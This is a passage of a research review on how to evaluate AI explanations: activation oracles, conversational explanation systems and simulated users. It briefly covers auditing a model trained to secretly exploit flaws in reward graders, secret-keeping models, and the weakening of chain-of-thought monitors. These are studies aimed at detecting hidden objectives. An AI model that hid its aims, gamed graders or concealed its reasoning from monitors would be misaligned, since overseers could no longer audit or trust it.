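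Autoencoders also have the problem of memory, because the verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the model under investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an autoencoder to an AI agent that was auditing a model with a hidden aim. The model had learned from fabricated documents about a supposed Oxford study of flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, and it exploited those flaws. The verbalizer's descriptions helped the agent discover this and sometimes mentioned the study. But the verbalizer had inherited the model's knowledge of the study, so it could have mentioned it even when the activation did not represent it. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it should matter to someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer.

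An input-only control can also favour the verbalizer. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read the autoencoder's descriptions than when it read the texts. Bazzani and Mossing conclude that the descriptions bring out knowledge that the model cannot readily report. However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could infer these things far better from the text alone. The clues were therefore in the text, and the comparison does not establish whether the explained model or the verbalizer drew the conclusion from them.

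### Reducing false descriptions

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to show where an answer comes from by using two models. The first reconstructs the original text from an activation without access to the question. The second answers the question from this reconstruction alone, so a reader can see whether an error was already in the reconstruction or arose in the answer. Further training rewarded reconstructions that preserved the text's general meaning, details, names and numbers.

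With activations from a Llama model, the score for general meaning was 17.1 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier method's, and the score for details was 9.3 points higher. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because Qwen3-32B both scored the results and supplied the training rewards. The reconstructions also became repetitive. In the version with the best score for general meaning, 37% of the outputs had repeats in at least half of their four-word sequences, up from under 2% before this training.

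The method's main limitation is that Zhao and colleagues compare each answer with the text that the explained model read, so a perfect score would mean perfect recovery of the input. Li and colleagues' objection still applies, because someone who already has the text learns nothing new about the model from such an answer. However, recovering the input accurately is useful for ruling out plainly false descriptions.

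Bazzani and Mossing instead added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones during the last 50 rounds of an autoencoder's training. They used a language model to check the claims against the text. This substantially improved the accuracy of the claims that could be checked, but it made the descriptions less likely to mention a concept that researchers had artificially added to the activations. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid false claims.

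No change tested in the study, including this one, made the descriptions better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in a different situation. They cite the finding, described earlier, that tools for reading activations gave no advantage in predicting the effects of edits to a prompt. If they are right, even a completely accurate description of an activation might not reveal what caused the model's behaviour.

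### Confidence and blind spots

An activation oracle's wrong answers look just like its right ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests ways to measure confidence in these answers, using 6,000 attempts to name a secret word for each combination of oracle and method. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number did not work. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

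Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came back worked better than asking the oracle how certain it was. In one example, an oracle claimed to be 100% certain of both a right and a wrong answer, but the right answer came back in 75% of its repeated attempts and the wrong one in 10%. The test suits verbalizers unusually well because nothing in the input identifies the secret. In other settings, an oracle might give the same answer 20 times because it consistently relies on its own knowledge, so agreement alone is not evidence of faithfulness.

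An auditor should be just as careful when an oracle finds nothing. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) expected that training an oracle on a model's activations would make it better at reading that model. In tests on models that gave hints about a secret word, an oracle trained on the original model, before it had a secret, recovered the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models with other secrets recovered it 71% of the time, and those trained on models with the same secret only 35%.

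The word was still detectable inside the oracles that failed to report it, so the information had reached them. They may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout their training but never helped them answer a training question. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse all requests for the secret. Still, training an oracle specially for a suspect model may make the oracle worse at finding what that model is hiding.

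Developers are adopting these tools despite such faults because the alternatives are getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term effort to describe neural networks completely to work with nearer uses in safety. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so chain-of-thought monitors have less to read. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but in December 2026 the team judged them not yet reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

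### The effect of the question

An oracle can give different answers about the same activations depending on what the user asks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles, and found that simple rewording raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points. A user might ask why an assistant gave a certain answer, or whether it did so out of ethical concern. The second question suggests an explanation that the oracle can repeat without basing it on the activations. An autoencoder produces its description without being asked a question, so an unexpected theme in that description is better evidence than a "yes" to a leading question.

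The form of the answer matters as well. Torrielli and colleagues compared free answers with a forced choice, in which they scored each of the 20 possible secret words:

| Oracle | Correct with a free answer | Correct with a forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Many of the wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". The oracles often had information about the right word that was missing from their free answers. But an auditor can only use a forced choice if the right answer is on the list, and someone searching for an unknown objective has no such list.

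Bersia and Gaintseva describe oracles as an interactive way to examine a model, since the user chooses what to ask and can ask again. Whether the exchange reveals a hidden fact depends on the user's questions as well as on the oracle. Published scores usually come from questions researchers prepared in advance. For each of their secret-keeping tests, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions, used separate prompts to see which worked better, and reported that one's result. An auditor who does not know the secret cannot choose a question this way.

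## How conversational explanation systems work and how their answers are scored

Most conversational explanation systems translate a user's question into calls to explanation tools, run the tools on the explained model and report the results in words. They work from outside the model, unlike an activation oracle, which answers questions by reading the model's activations. Developers build conversational systems for people who have trouble choosing an explanation method, interpreting its output or getting an answer to a follow-up question.

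Developers of later systems often compare them with TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) presented in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. It explains models that classify rows of a table, such as loan applications or patient records. Suppose the invented lender connects it to its model. A loan officer asks about the applicant who missed a payment and earns $25,000: "Why did the model refuse her, and would $10,000 more have helped?" To answer correctly, the system must:

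1. interpret the question;
2. choose a suitable tool;
3. get a correct result by running the tool on the model;
4. put the result into words without changing it.

If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer is right only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. An evaluator who checked only the wording would report 90% accuracy and miss the errors in about 24% of answers.

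### Interpreting the question

TalkToModel turns the officer's question into a short program made of fixed operations. The program selects the applicant, generates an explanation, raises her income by $10,000 and computes a new prediction. A language model writes the program, and the system blocks any output that would break the programming language's grammar. The program will therefore run, but it may answer a different question from the one the officer asked. If it sets her income to $10,000 instead of adding $10,000, the new prediction will still be a refusal, and the officer will wrongly conclude that a higher income would not have helped.

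Exact-match parsing accuracy detects this error. It is the share of test questions for which the system's program is identical to the correct one. For each of three datasets, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions with their correct programs and had crowd workers reword the questions. The best version of TalkToModel parsed 63.5% of questions correctly on the loan data, 66.4% on the reoffending data and 76.8% on the diabetes data. Accuracy was 24.1% to 51.2% on questions that needed a combination of operations missing from the training examples.

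Newer systems give a general-purpose language model a list of functions and let it choose which to call. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that explains forecasts of a building's energy use, and compares its 94% accuracy with TalkToModel's 76.8%. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimXAI, a conversation layer that can replace the one in an existing system. For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), 103 participants typed 1,251 questions of their own, and the researchers checked a random 100.

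| Source | Test questions | What has to be right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | 536, mostly reworded by crowd workers | operations and their details | 63.5–76.8% |
| Krjutškov and colleagues | two sets of 100, mostly written by language models | functions and their details | 74–94%, depending on the language model |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 462 single questions and 97 from conversations | function only | 86–96% |
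| *Explanation Navigator* | 100 typed by study participants | choice of tool | 83% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the systems, because the questions, the available functions and the standard of correctness differ. The 76.8% is also the highest of TalkToModel's three results.

Scoring only the function would miss the officer's problem, because setting an income and raising it can be the same function with different details. Nguyen and colleagues give a real example of this kind of error. A user asked TalkToModel what the diabetes model would predict if a patient's glucose was 50, and then asked, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left glucose at 50, set the body mass index to 105 and reported that diabetes was likely. With glucose at 105, the model predicted no diabetes.

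The reply stated both numbers, so an attentive user could have noticed the mistake. The Explainability Assistant similarly describes what it plans to do and lists the functions it will run. This helps with live questions, for which nobody has written a correct program in advance. Counting visible failures is less informative. Slack and colleagues report that the conversational part of TalkToModel failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 inputs in their user study, but this count probably leaves out questions that the system misread and answered anyway.

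### Choosing and running a tool

Several attribution methods could answer the officer's "why". TalkToModel chooses among five candidates: SHAP, a widely used tool that estimates Shapley values, and four versions of LIME, which fits a simple model to the explained model's outputs on similar inputs. For each candidate, the system adds small random noise to the features that the method ranks highest and measures how far the output moves:

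fudge(S) = average of |f(x) − f(x with noise on the features in S)|

faithfulness = fudge(top 1) + fudge(top 2) + … + fudge(top K)

Here f(x) is the model's output and K is half the number of features, rounded down. The system uses the method with the highest total, unless the user asks for a particular one. If totals differ by less than 0.01, it uses the method whose rankings change less when the input changes slightly.

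This score works like a removal score but adds noise instead of deleting features. The system computes it while the user waits, which few other systems attempt. But the score can lead the system to choose the wrong method. Small noise would almost never lift an income of $25,000 above the lender's $30,000 threshold, so income would look irrelevant even though the refusal depended on it. The formula also ignores the sign of each importance number, so an attribution with every sign reversed would get the same score, even though it would show the officer a missed payment as having helped the applicant.

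The system answers the second half of the officer's question by changing the income and rerunning the model, which now approves the loan. That answer is correct because it reports the model's actual output. The "why" half relies on an attribution, which may misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found the weakness that TalkToModel's score cannot detect. It compared SHAP's numbers for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of artificially changing those features. The numbers correlated moderately with the size of the effects (0.26 and 0.28 in two set-ups) but had no detectable correlation with their direction. The result may not carry over to a lender's model, because the test used internal features rather than entries on a form. Still, it is a reason to check the direction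 separately before telling anyone that a factor counted for or against them.

### Putting the result into words

TalkToModel fills in prepared sentences, which leaves little room for unsupported claims. SimXAI has a language model write the reply, so Nguyen and colleagues also had to test response-to-tool faithfulness, which is the extent to which a reply preserves what the tool returned and adds nothing unsupported.

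To test SimXAI, researchers wrote 71 question and answer pairs about two models, one that classifies the sentiment of texts and one that predicts heart rate. The questions covered predictions, explanations, the models and their data. For each question, the researchers prepared the correct tool output by hand and judged whether SimXAI's reply preserved it. The replies did so in 93.6% of cases for the sentiment model and 91.5% for the heart rate model. Only about five or six replies failed in all, so a larger test could give a noticeably different rate.

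SimXAI chose the right function for 92.5% of questions in the sentiment conversations and 96% in the heart-rate conversations. If its errors in choosing a function and in wording are independent, it gets both right about 87% of the time. This estimate does not account for wrong details or errors in the tool itself.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked a language model to judge the replies. Its verdicts matched the human ones about 90% of the time, which they consider promising for automatic evaluation. But more than 91% of the replies were faithful, so a judge that approved every reply would have matched the human verdicts slightly more often. The share of unfaithful replies that the judge identified would be the useful figure.

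### Rank, sign and value accuracy

For longer summaries of an attribution, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, replaced the single verdict with three scores. One language model writes a summary of a SHAP table. Another reads the summary and extracts three things about every feature it mentions: its place in the order of importance, whether it raised or lowered the prediction, and its value in the input. A program then compares these with the table:

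accuracy = number of extracted items that match the table / number of items checked

The calculation gives separate figures for rank, sign and value. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) shows a summary of four factors behind a prediction that a student will pass or fail. The summary gives the student's score for going out as 5 instead of 4, describes weekend drinking as helpful when the table lists it as harmful, and swaps the ranks of going out and past failures. If everything else is correct, rank accuracy is 2/4 = 0.50, since the swap puts two factors in the wrong place. Sign accuracy is 3/4 = 0.75.

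Value accuracy depends on how the evaluator treats features for which the summary gives no number. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave them out, while He and Martens count them as correct. If the student's summary gave only two numbers and one was wrong, it would score 0.50 under the first rule and 0.75 under the second. A summary with no numbers gets a perfect score under the second rule.

The extraction worked well in a small check. GPT-4o found errors in all 60 summaries based on scrambled tables and wrongly reported an error in only 1 of 53 correct ones. Scrambling usually puts several errors into the same summary, so the check is weaker evidence that GPT-4o would notice a single error.

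Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then gave four language models tables with the order of importance reversed and every sign flipped. One such table might imply that scoring five goals lowers a football team's chance of having the man of the match. Between 15 and 31% of the models' statements still agreed with the original table, whereas almost none would have if the models had reported the false signs. The models had apparently replaced some of the false signs with more plausible ones.

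In this experiment the replacements were improvements, because the tables were false. But a correct attribution can look just as strange. If a cancer model really relies on the name of the hospital, a language model that replaces that attribution with a more plausible one hides the most important thing the user could have learned.

Such errors may also affect some people more than others. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable predictions about loan applicants, employees and students. Certain entries on a form led the models to make plausible but false statements, and some social groups had those entries more often, so they received less faithful explanations. An average over everyone would hide this difference. Using a more faithful language model solved the problem, but withholding attributes such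 as sex, age and race from the model did not, because other entries caused the errors.

He and Martens used the scores both to grade summaries and to correct them. A checker extracts the ranks, signs and values and reports any mistakes, and a writer then revises the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, unfaithful summaries fell from 30 in 100 to 3 in 100 over three rounds. The checker also produced the final score, so errors it consistently missed would not lower that score. In two versions of the system that included another agent to make the text flow better, rank accuracy fell on four of the five datasets.

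### Correct reports of incorrect results

All these wording scores treat the tool's output as the truth. Suppose a faulty tool gives the applicant's short time in the job as the main reason for the refusal, although the lender's model does not use time in the job. If the officer's system repeats this accurately, its reply is faithful to the tool, and its rank, sign and value accuracy can all be 1. Nguyen and colleagues state that their score does not test the tool, and both studies of written summaries assume that the SHAP table is right.

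Fluent wording can make such an error harder to notice, because the explanation may include a sensible reason why lenders care about job stability. A row of importance numbers at least looks like the output of a method that might fail.

### Testing the claims in a draft

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, check a draft answer against the explained model before the user sees it. In their method, Faithful Agentic XAI or FAX, a language model first calls the tools and writes a draft as usual. It then does the following:

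1. It splits the draft into separate claims about the model, each specific enough to test.
2. It records where each claim came from: a direct run of the explained model, a less reliable tool such as SHAP, or the language model's general knowledge.
3. For each doubtful claim, it works out how the explained model should behave on an edited input if the claim is true.
4. It runs the explained model on the edited input, with up to three tool calls per claim.
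5. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or hedges those with unclear results.

In one of their examples, a draft says that a game-playing model made a stone pickaxe because it prioritized gathering iron. FAX can delete the iron from the scene and run the model again. If the model still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails. The same procedure would catch the false claim about the loan applicant, because the lender's model would still refuse her if she had been in the job for ten years.

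A correct claim can also fail a test. If an applicant has a missed payment and a low income, and either would be enough for a refusal, removing only one doesn't change the decision. Testing them one at a time would therefore reject both claims, even though they are jointly correct. FAX could remove both together, but only if the language model generates that test. Kim and colleagues warn that even a claim that passes holds only for the inputs tested.

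### The game benchmark

Kim and colleagues measured whether this helps by training three models to play Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. They rewarded the Diamond Seeker for progress towards diamonds and the Item Hoarder for a large inventory, and penalized the Pacifist for attacking monsters. Two of these models may take the same action in the same scene for different reasons, so a general account of good play is not enough to explain them.

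The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with one of the models, a moment in a game and a question. The questions ask why the model did something (such as "Why does the model craft a pickaxe instead of a sword?"), what it would do if the scene changed, when it would take a certain action, or what it plans to do.

An evaluating language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each prediction pairs a change to the scene with the action that the explanation implies the game-playing model would then take. The benchmark makes the change, runs the game-playing model and checks whether it takes the predicted action. The faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions, a form of the counterfactual simulatability described earlier. Language models also rate how informative and how fluent the explanation is.

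| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard that displays raw tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Plain language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model that uses tools freely | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the testing stage | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Each figure is an average over three runs. The plain language model wrote almost perfectly fluent explanations, but only 14% of the predictions based on them were right. Access to tools made little difference, as the methods other than FAX all scored between 0.14 and 0.20, far below FAX. FAX did best on "why" questions (0.54) and worst on questions about when the model would do something (0.35).

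FAX also writes its answer a second time, but this rewriting alone does not explain its gain. Kim and colleagues had the language model rewrite the same first drafts after reflecting on what to keep, revise or remove, without running any tests. These answers scored 0.18, the same as the unrevised drafts, while FAX scored 0.40 in that evaluation and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

The experiment does not show that the tests have to target particular claims. FAX runs the game-playing model more often than the other methods, so it has more direct observations to report. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare FAX with a method that makes the same number of extra runs on inputs chosen for other reasons. The testing stage also raises token use from 14,900 to about 38,700 per question.

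### Knowing the task or knowing the model

Kim and colleagues also tried the three datasets from the TalkToModel study. Here the evaluator predicted whether an edit would raise or lower the explained model's estimated probability, so guessing would score about 0.50. The plain language model scored highest, at 0.74, although it had no access to the model it was explaining. FAX scored 0.70 and TalkToModel 0.65.

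Diabetes, reoffending and credit risk are familiar subjects. A language model has already learned that high glucose goes with diabetes, and any reasonably accurate diabetes model will have learned the same thing. "High glucose raised the predicted risk" is therefore likely to be true whichever diabetes model the user asks about. An answer based on this general knowledge can score as well as one based on the particular model.

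To separate the two, Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset (glucose, the number of earlier crimes and the loan amount) and retrained the models, so that general knowledge still pointed to features the new models could not use. The plain language model's average fell to 0.60 in the paper's tables, or 0.68 in its text, while FAX stayed at about 0.70. This only weakly supports their explanation, because most of the fall came from the reoffending data, and on diabetes the plain language model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.79.

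### How to read the 0.46

FAX's faithfulness score of 0.46 means that 46% of the predictions one evaluating model derived from its explanations were correct, not that 46% of the statements in them were true. The score changes with the evaluation. It fell to 0.40 when Kim and colleagues repeated the evaluation for the comparison with reflection, and to 0.28 with a smaller evaluating model. FAX still ranked first each time, so the score is more useful for comparing methods than as an absolute measure.

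The tests also depend on the explanation. One that makes a few simple claims may lead to easier predictions than one that describes a whole strategy. Kim and colleagues therefore report informativeness alongside faithfulness, and suggest adding a set of test scenes that is the same for every explanation.

FAX's answer can also include the results of edits it has just run, so the evaluator might predict outcomes it has already been shown. In the tests on tabular data, a prediction that copied an edit from the explanation counted for only 0.3 of a normal one. Kim and colleagues describe no such discount for the game, so part of FAX's advantage there may come from the evaluator repeating results it was given.

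Qwen3-32B both wrote the explanations and made the predictions, and the smaller evaluator came from the same model family. A stronger model might design better tests or need them less. No people took part, so the study does not show whether a human reader would predict the game-playing models any better.

The benchmark also scores only one answer to one question, so it doesn't measure how well a system handles follow-ups. For example, a user might ask when the Pacifist attacks monsters, and then whether it would still attack with less health.

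## Why a score for one answer does not measure a whole conversation

Most of the scores described so far assume a fixed explanation, a fixed question and a reader who cannot influence either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, for example, the judging model must predict the explained model's next answer from one finished explanation and cannot ask the explainer anything.

A conversation breaks all three assumptions because the user chooses the questions, each reply affects what she asks next, and a language model may adapt its replies to what she has already said. An evaluator can still score each reply separately and average the results, but the average can be perfect even if the conversation leaves the user with a false belief about the model.

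### True answers and a false rule

Another invented lender uses a model that approves an application only if the applicant's income is high and her postcode is not on a list of flagged areas. Debt makes no difference. The model refuses an applicant who has a low income, high debt and an unflagged postcode.

She asks a conversational system whether a high income would have got her the loan, and it correctly answers yes. She then asks whether paying off her debt would have got her the loan, and it correctly answers no. She concludes that a high income is enough. The table compares her rule with the model's decisions for all eight possible applicants. Each row covers two applicants, one with high debt and one with low debt.

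| Income | Postcode | Model's decision | Her prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | not flagged | refuse | refuse |
| low | flagged | refuse | refuse |
| high | not flagged | approve | approve |
| high | flagged | refuse | approve |

Her rule is right for six of the eight applicants but wrong for the two with a high income and a flagged postcode. If her well-paid brother lives in a flagged postcode, she will wrongly tell him to expect a loan.

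An evaluator who edits the applicant's form and reruns the model will find both answers correct. If the applicant had asked whether her postcode counted against her, the true answer would have been no, and she would have become more confident in the wrong rule. No question that changes just one thing on her form can expose the mistake. Her rule correctly predicts that a high income would turn the refusal into an approval, and that a flagged postcode or a lower debt would not. She would discover the mistake only by asking about a high income and a flagged postcode together.

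A single fixed explanation could also leave out the postcode, but an evaluator can read the whole text and check what is missing. In a conversation, the omissions depend on what each user asks. *Explanation Navigator* calls an explanation "leaky" when users fill such gaps with their own assumptions.

The same thing can happen when the system chooses what to discuss. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that selects cases for a person to help with and explains its prediction for each one. It has learned one region of the data well but misclassifies several clusters elsewhere with high confidence, so it does not select cases from them. The person sees good predictions with good explanations and may conclude that the classifier works well everywhere. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine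 Learning*, a review by Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), warns that explanations can each be faithful and still give a "deceptively optimistic" picture if they do not cover the range of the model's behaviour.

*Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020) calls this narrative bias. It proposes showing the user a summary of the whole model, such as a set of rules, and letting her pick the cases to examine. A rule summarising the loan model would reveal the postcode condition immediately. For a large neural network, a summary short enough to read can only be approximate, so the user sees more of the model's behaviour, but somewhat less accurately.

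### The path through a conversation

A conversation path is the sequence of questions and answers in one user's exchange. Suppose a system handles four types of question: why the model made a decision, what would change it, how the model treats similar people, and how confident it is. A five-question conversation can then take 4⁵ = 1,024 different paths, even if every user words each type of question the same way. An evaluator who tests 50 paths covers less than 5% of them.

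That number overstates the difficulty for simple systems. If each type of question always gets the same reply, whatever came before, the evaluator has only four replies to check, and a user can see only 15 different combinations of them. A language model that bases each reply on the whole conversation may answer the same question differently depending on what came before. Checking its replies in isolation therefore does not establish what it will tell a user who has asked other questions first.

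Some recent work tests longer exchanges. *SimXAI* describes tests on 18 written conversations, some as long as 24 turns, but these tests scored whether the system chose the right function for each question. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, has a language model score complete dialogues. The total is a weighted sum of seven ratings from 0 to 1, including awareness of context and realism. These ratings measure how well another language model plays the user, and none concerns faithfulness to an explained model, so a dialogue full of false explanations could get a high total.

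Averaging faithfulness over the turns would at least measure the right property, but it ignores the order of the turns. Suppose two conversations each contain nine true replies and one false one. In the first, the system gives the false reply early and then corrects it. In the second, the false reply is the final piece of advice. Both average 90%, although only the second user is likely to act on the false reply.

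### Answers adapted to the user

Mathur and Desai (2026) argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* that researchers still mostly study explanations as fixed objects, and that they should study the whole exchange instead. In one of their scenarios, a tutoring system gives a student the same explanation of an algebra problem three times. The explanation is correct, but it does not address her difficulty, which is deciding which term to isolate first. A measure that scores each answer separately would give the third attempt the same score as the first.

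In another scenario, which has the opposite problem, David tells a travel assistant that he is travelling with a child, likes the outdoors and has a small budget. The assistant recommends a destination. When he asks why, it replies that it favoured family-friendly parks over cities because he had mentioned the child and the outdoors. This may be the real reason, or the assistant may have made its choice first and then put together a justification from his remarks. David cannot tell which, because the explanation would sound equally well suited to him either way.

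An evaluator who can rerun the conversation can test whether the remark about the child affected the recommendation by deleting it, asking for a recommendation several more times, and seeing whether the destination changes. If it does not, the child probably made little difference, unless the outdoors alone was enough to produce the same choice. This is a counterfactual input made by editing the conversation's history instead of a form. The test is harder to use in longer exchanges, because David's later messages may refer back to the deleted remark.

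### Agentic interpretability

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want explanations to depend on the user. In what they call agentic interpretability, a language model actively helps a person to understand it over several turns by keeping track of what the person knows and where she is confused. In one of their hypothetical examples, a chess model detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and designs puzzles to teach her a concept that no human player has yet grasped.

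Kim, Hewitt and colleagues describe the user as "human-entangled-in-the-loop". A "human in the loop" usually supervises a system or gives it feedback. In an interactive explanation, the person's replies also help to determine the explanation, so an evaluator who replaces the person changes the explanation being tested. The researchers concede that this makes it exceptionally difficult to reproduce results, run controlled comparisons or isolate the effect of one factor.

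Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that the interpretation depends on the path of the conversation and that there are too many possible paths to benchmark systematically. The original proposal had already conceded most of this. They also stress that a model's fluent account of itself may not reflect the computation behind its output, whichever path the conversation takes.

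Controlled comparisons between two explainers are difficult because their users may ask different questions. After the first reply, one explainer's user might ask about debt and the other's about her postcode. If the second user ends up with a better understanding, her explainer may have given better answers, or she may have asked a better question. The evaluator could make the test repeatable by putting the same five questions to both explainers, but this would remove the users' choice of questions, which is the main difference between an interactive explanation and a fixed one.

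An evaluator can still compare two explainers by randomly assigning many users to them, an approach neither paper develops. Differences between the users then tend to even out, so the average results are comparable even though no two conversations match. If 60% of one explainer's users reach a correct understanding and 70% of the other's do, for example, the evaluator needs about 350 users for each explainer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

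### Language models in place of users

Language models can hold hundreds of conversations cheaply, and Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest using them in place of users while a method is being developed. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) proposes simulated users and a language model as judge, on the grounds that testing with real users is infeasible for so many kinds of user and task.

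There is some evidence for using simulated users in place of people. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites a study in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did on document writing and on mathematics tutoring, which is fairly close to explanation.

Evidence from customer-service tests is less encouraging. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 airline and retail tasks with an AI agent, then compared them with 31 user simulators. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made an error, they often tried something else instead of objecting. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

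These habits could hide the problem in the loan example. A simulated applicant who gives her income, debt and postcode in her first message may prompt the system to explain how all three matter, whereas a real applicant who asks about one thing at a time may never hear about the postcode.

The choice of simulator also affects the results. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the simulated user, which moved the agent's average score on 375 tasks by 15.2 points. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user had broken its instructions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found differences of up to 9 points in an agent's success rate between simulators. Simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an explainer that passed a test with simulated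 users might still serve those speakers badly.

A comparison of two explainers can be unfair even when both are tested with the same simulator. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that experiments on simulated users can behave like observational studies. Changing the agent's instructions may also change the simulated user's traits, such as education or income. The evaluator would then be comparing the explainers on different groups of users.

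Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested something especially relevant to explanations, which is how users react when an assistant challenges or endorses something they believe. Huang took real conversations with ChatGPT, had a simulator based on the model GPT-6 Luna write the user's next message, and compared it with the message the real user had sent. The table gives the share of replies that disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's own view:

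| The assistant | Its position, according to a judge | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| challenges the user | correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| challenges the user | incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| endorses the user's view | correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| endorses the user's view | incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users objected mainly when the assistant disagreed with them, while simulated users objected mainly when the assistant was wrong, even if it agreed with them. In one conversation, the assistant endorsed the user's mistaken view about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulated user refuted the view it was supposed to hold.

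The last row matters most for explanations, because it covers users who believe something false and hear it confirmed. The simulator objected nearly five times as often as real users did. If it were used to test an explainer, the simulator would correct many misunderstandings that real people would keep. The exact figures are uncertain, since language models labelled the replies and judged which positions were correct. Two Claude models, also used as simulators, responded to agreement and disagreement much as people do, although they objected far more often overall.

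Better simulators may be possible. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained one on human conversations and on 13 realistic kinds of behaviour. Agents that trained with it did better than agents that trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. But the users in the final test were nine language models, so the result is only indirect evidence about people.

### Summaries, predictions and results

Another approach is to let the conversation run freely and evaluate a written summary at the end. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the model write a report, like the minutes of a meeting, which people can share, check and criticize. An evaluator can apply existing scores to the report because its text is fixed.

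The report can omit the same information as the conversation. For the refused applicant, it might state that a high income would have got her the loan and that her debt made no difference. Both statements are true, so a system that checks each claim against the model would approve them. A fuller report might mention the postcode condition, but it would then score better than the conversation it summarizes. Asking the applicant to write the summary would reveal more. She might write "You get the loan if your income is high", which is a claim about all applicants, so an evaluator can test it on the model and find the error.

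Prediction tests directly measure what the user has learned. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict a model's outputs at three stages of a dialogue experiment. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues recommend similar tests, in which the user predicts how the model will treat new cases.

The result depends heavily on which cases the evaluator chooses. If all the test applicants live in unflagged postcodes, the refused applicant predicts every decision correctly. She scores 75% on the full set of eight and 0% on the two with high incomes and flagged postcodes. The comparison with no explanation can also be misleading. Someone who had never seen the conversation and predicted a refusal every time would also be right for six of the eight, so Normalized Simulatability Gain would be zero, even though the applicant has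 learned how to get a loan herself. A user can also ask the explainer about the test cases, so the evaluator has to keep them out of the conversation.

Language models are poor substitutes for people here too, because they may predict well without using the conversation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model only a description of a task and the names of the possible answers. On several datasets, it predicted more than 70% of the explained model's outputs. Half of those outputs were wrong answers to the task, so predicting the correct answer every time would have scored 50%. The predicting model apparently tended to make the same mistakes as the explained model. Explanations usually added little, though they helped more on a harder task with easily confused answers.

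Hiding the names of the answers did not solve the problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" was then a baseline that revealed which name each hidden label stood for and contained no other information about the explained model. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline in every test of this kind, along with more cases in which the explained model is wrong.

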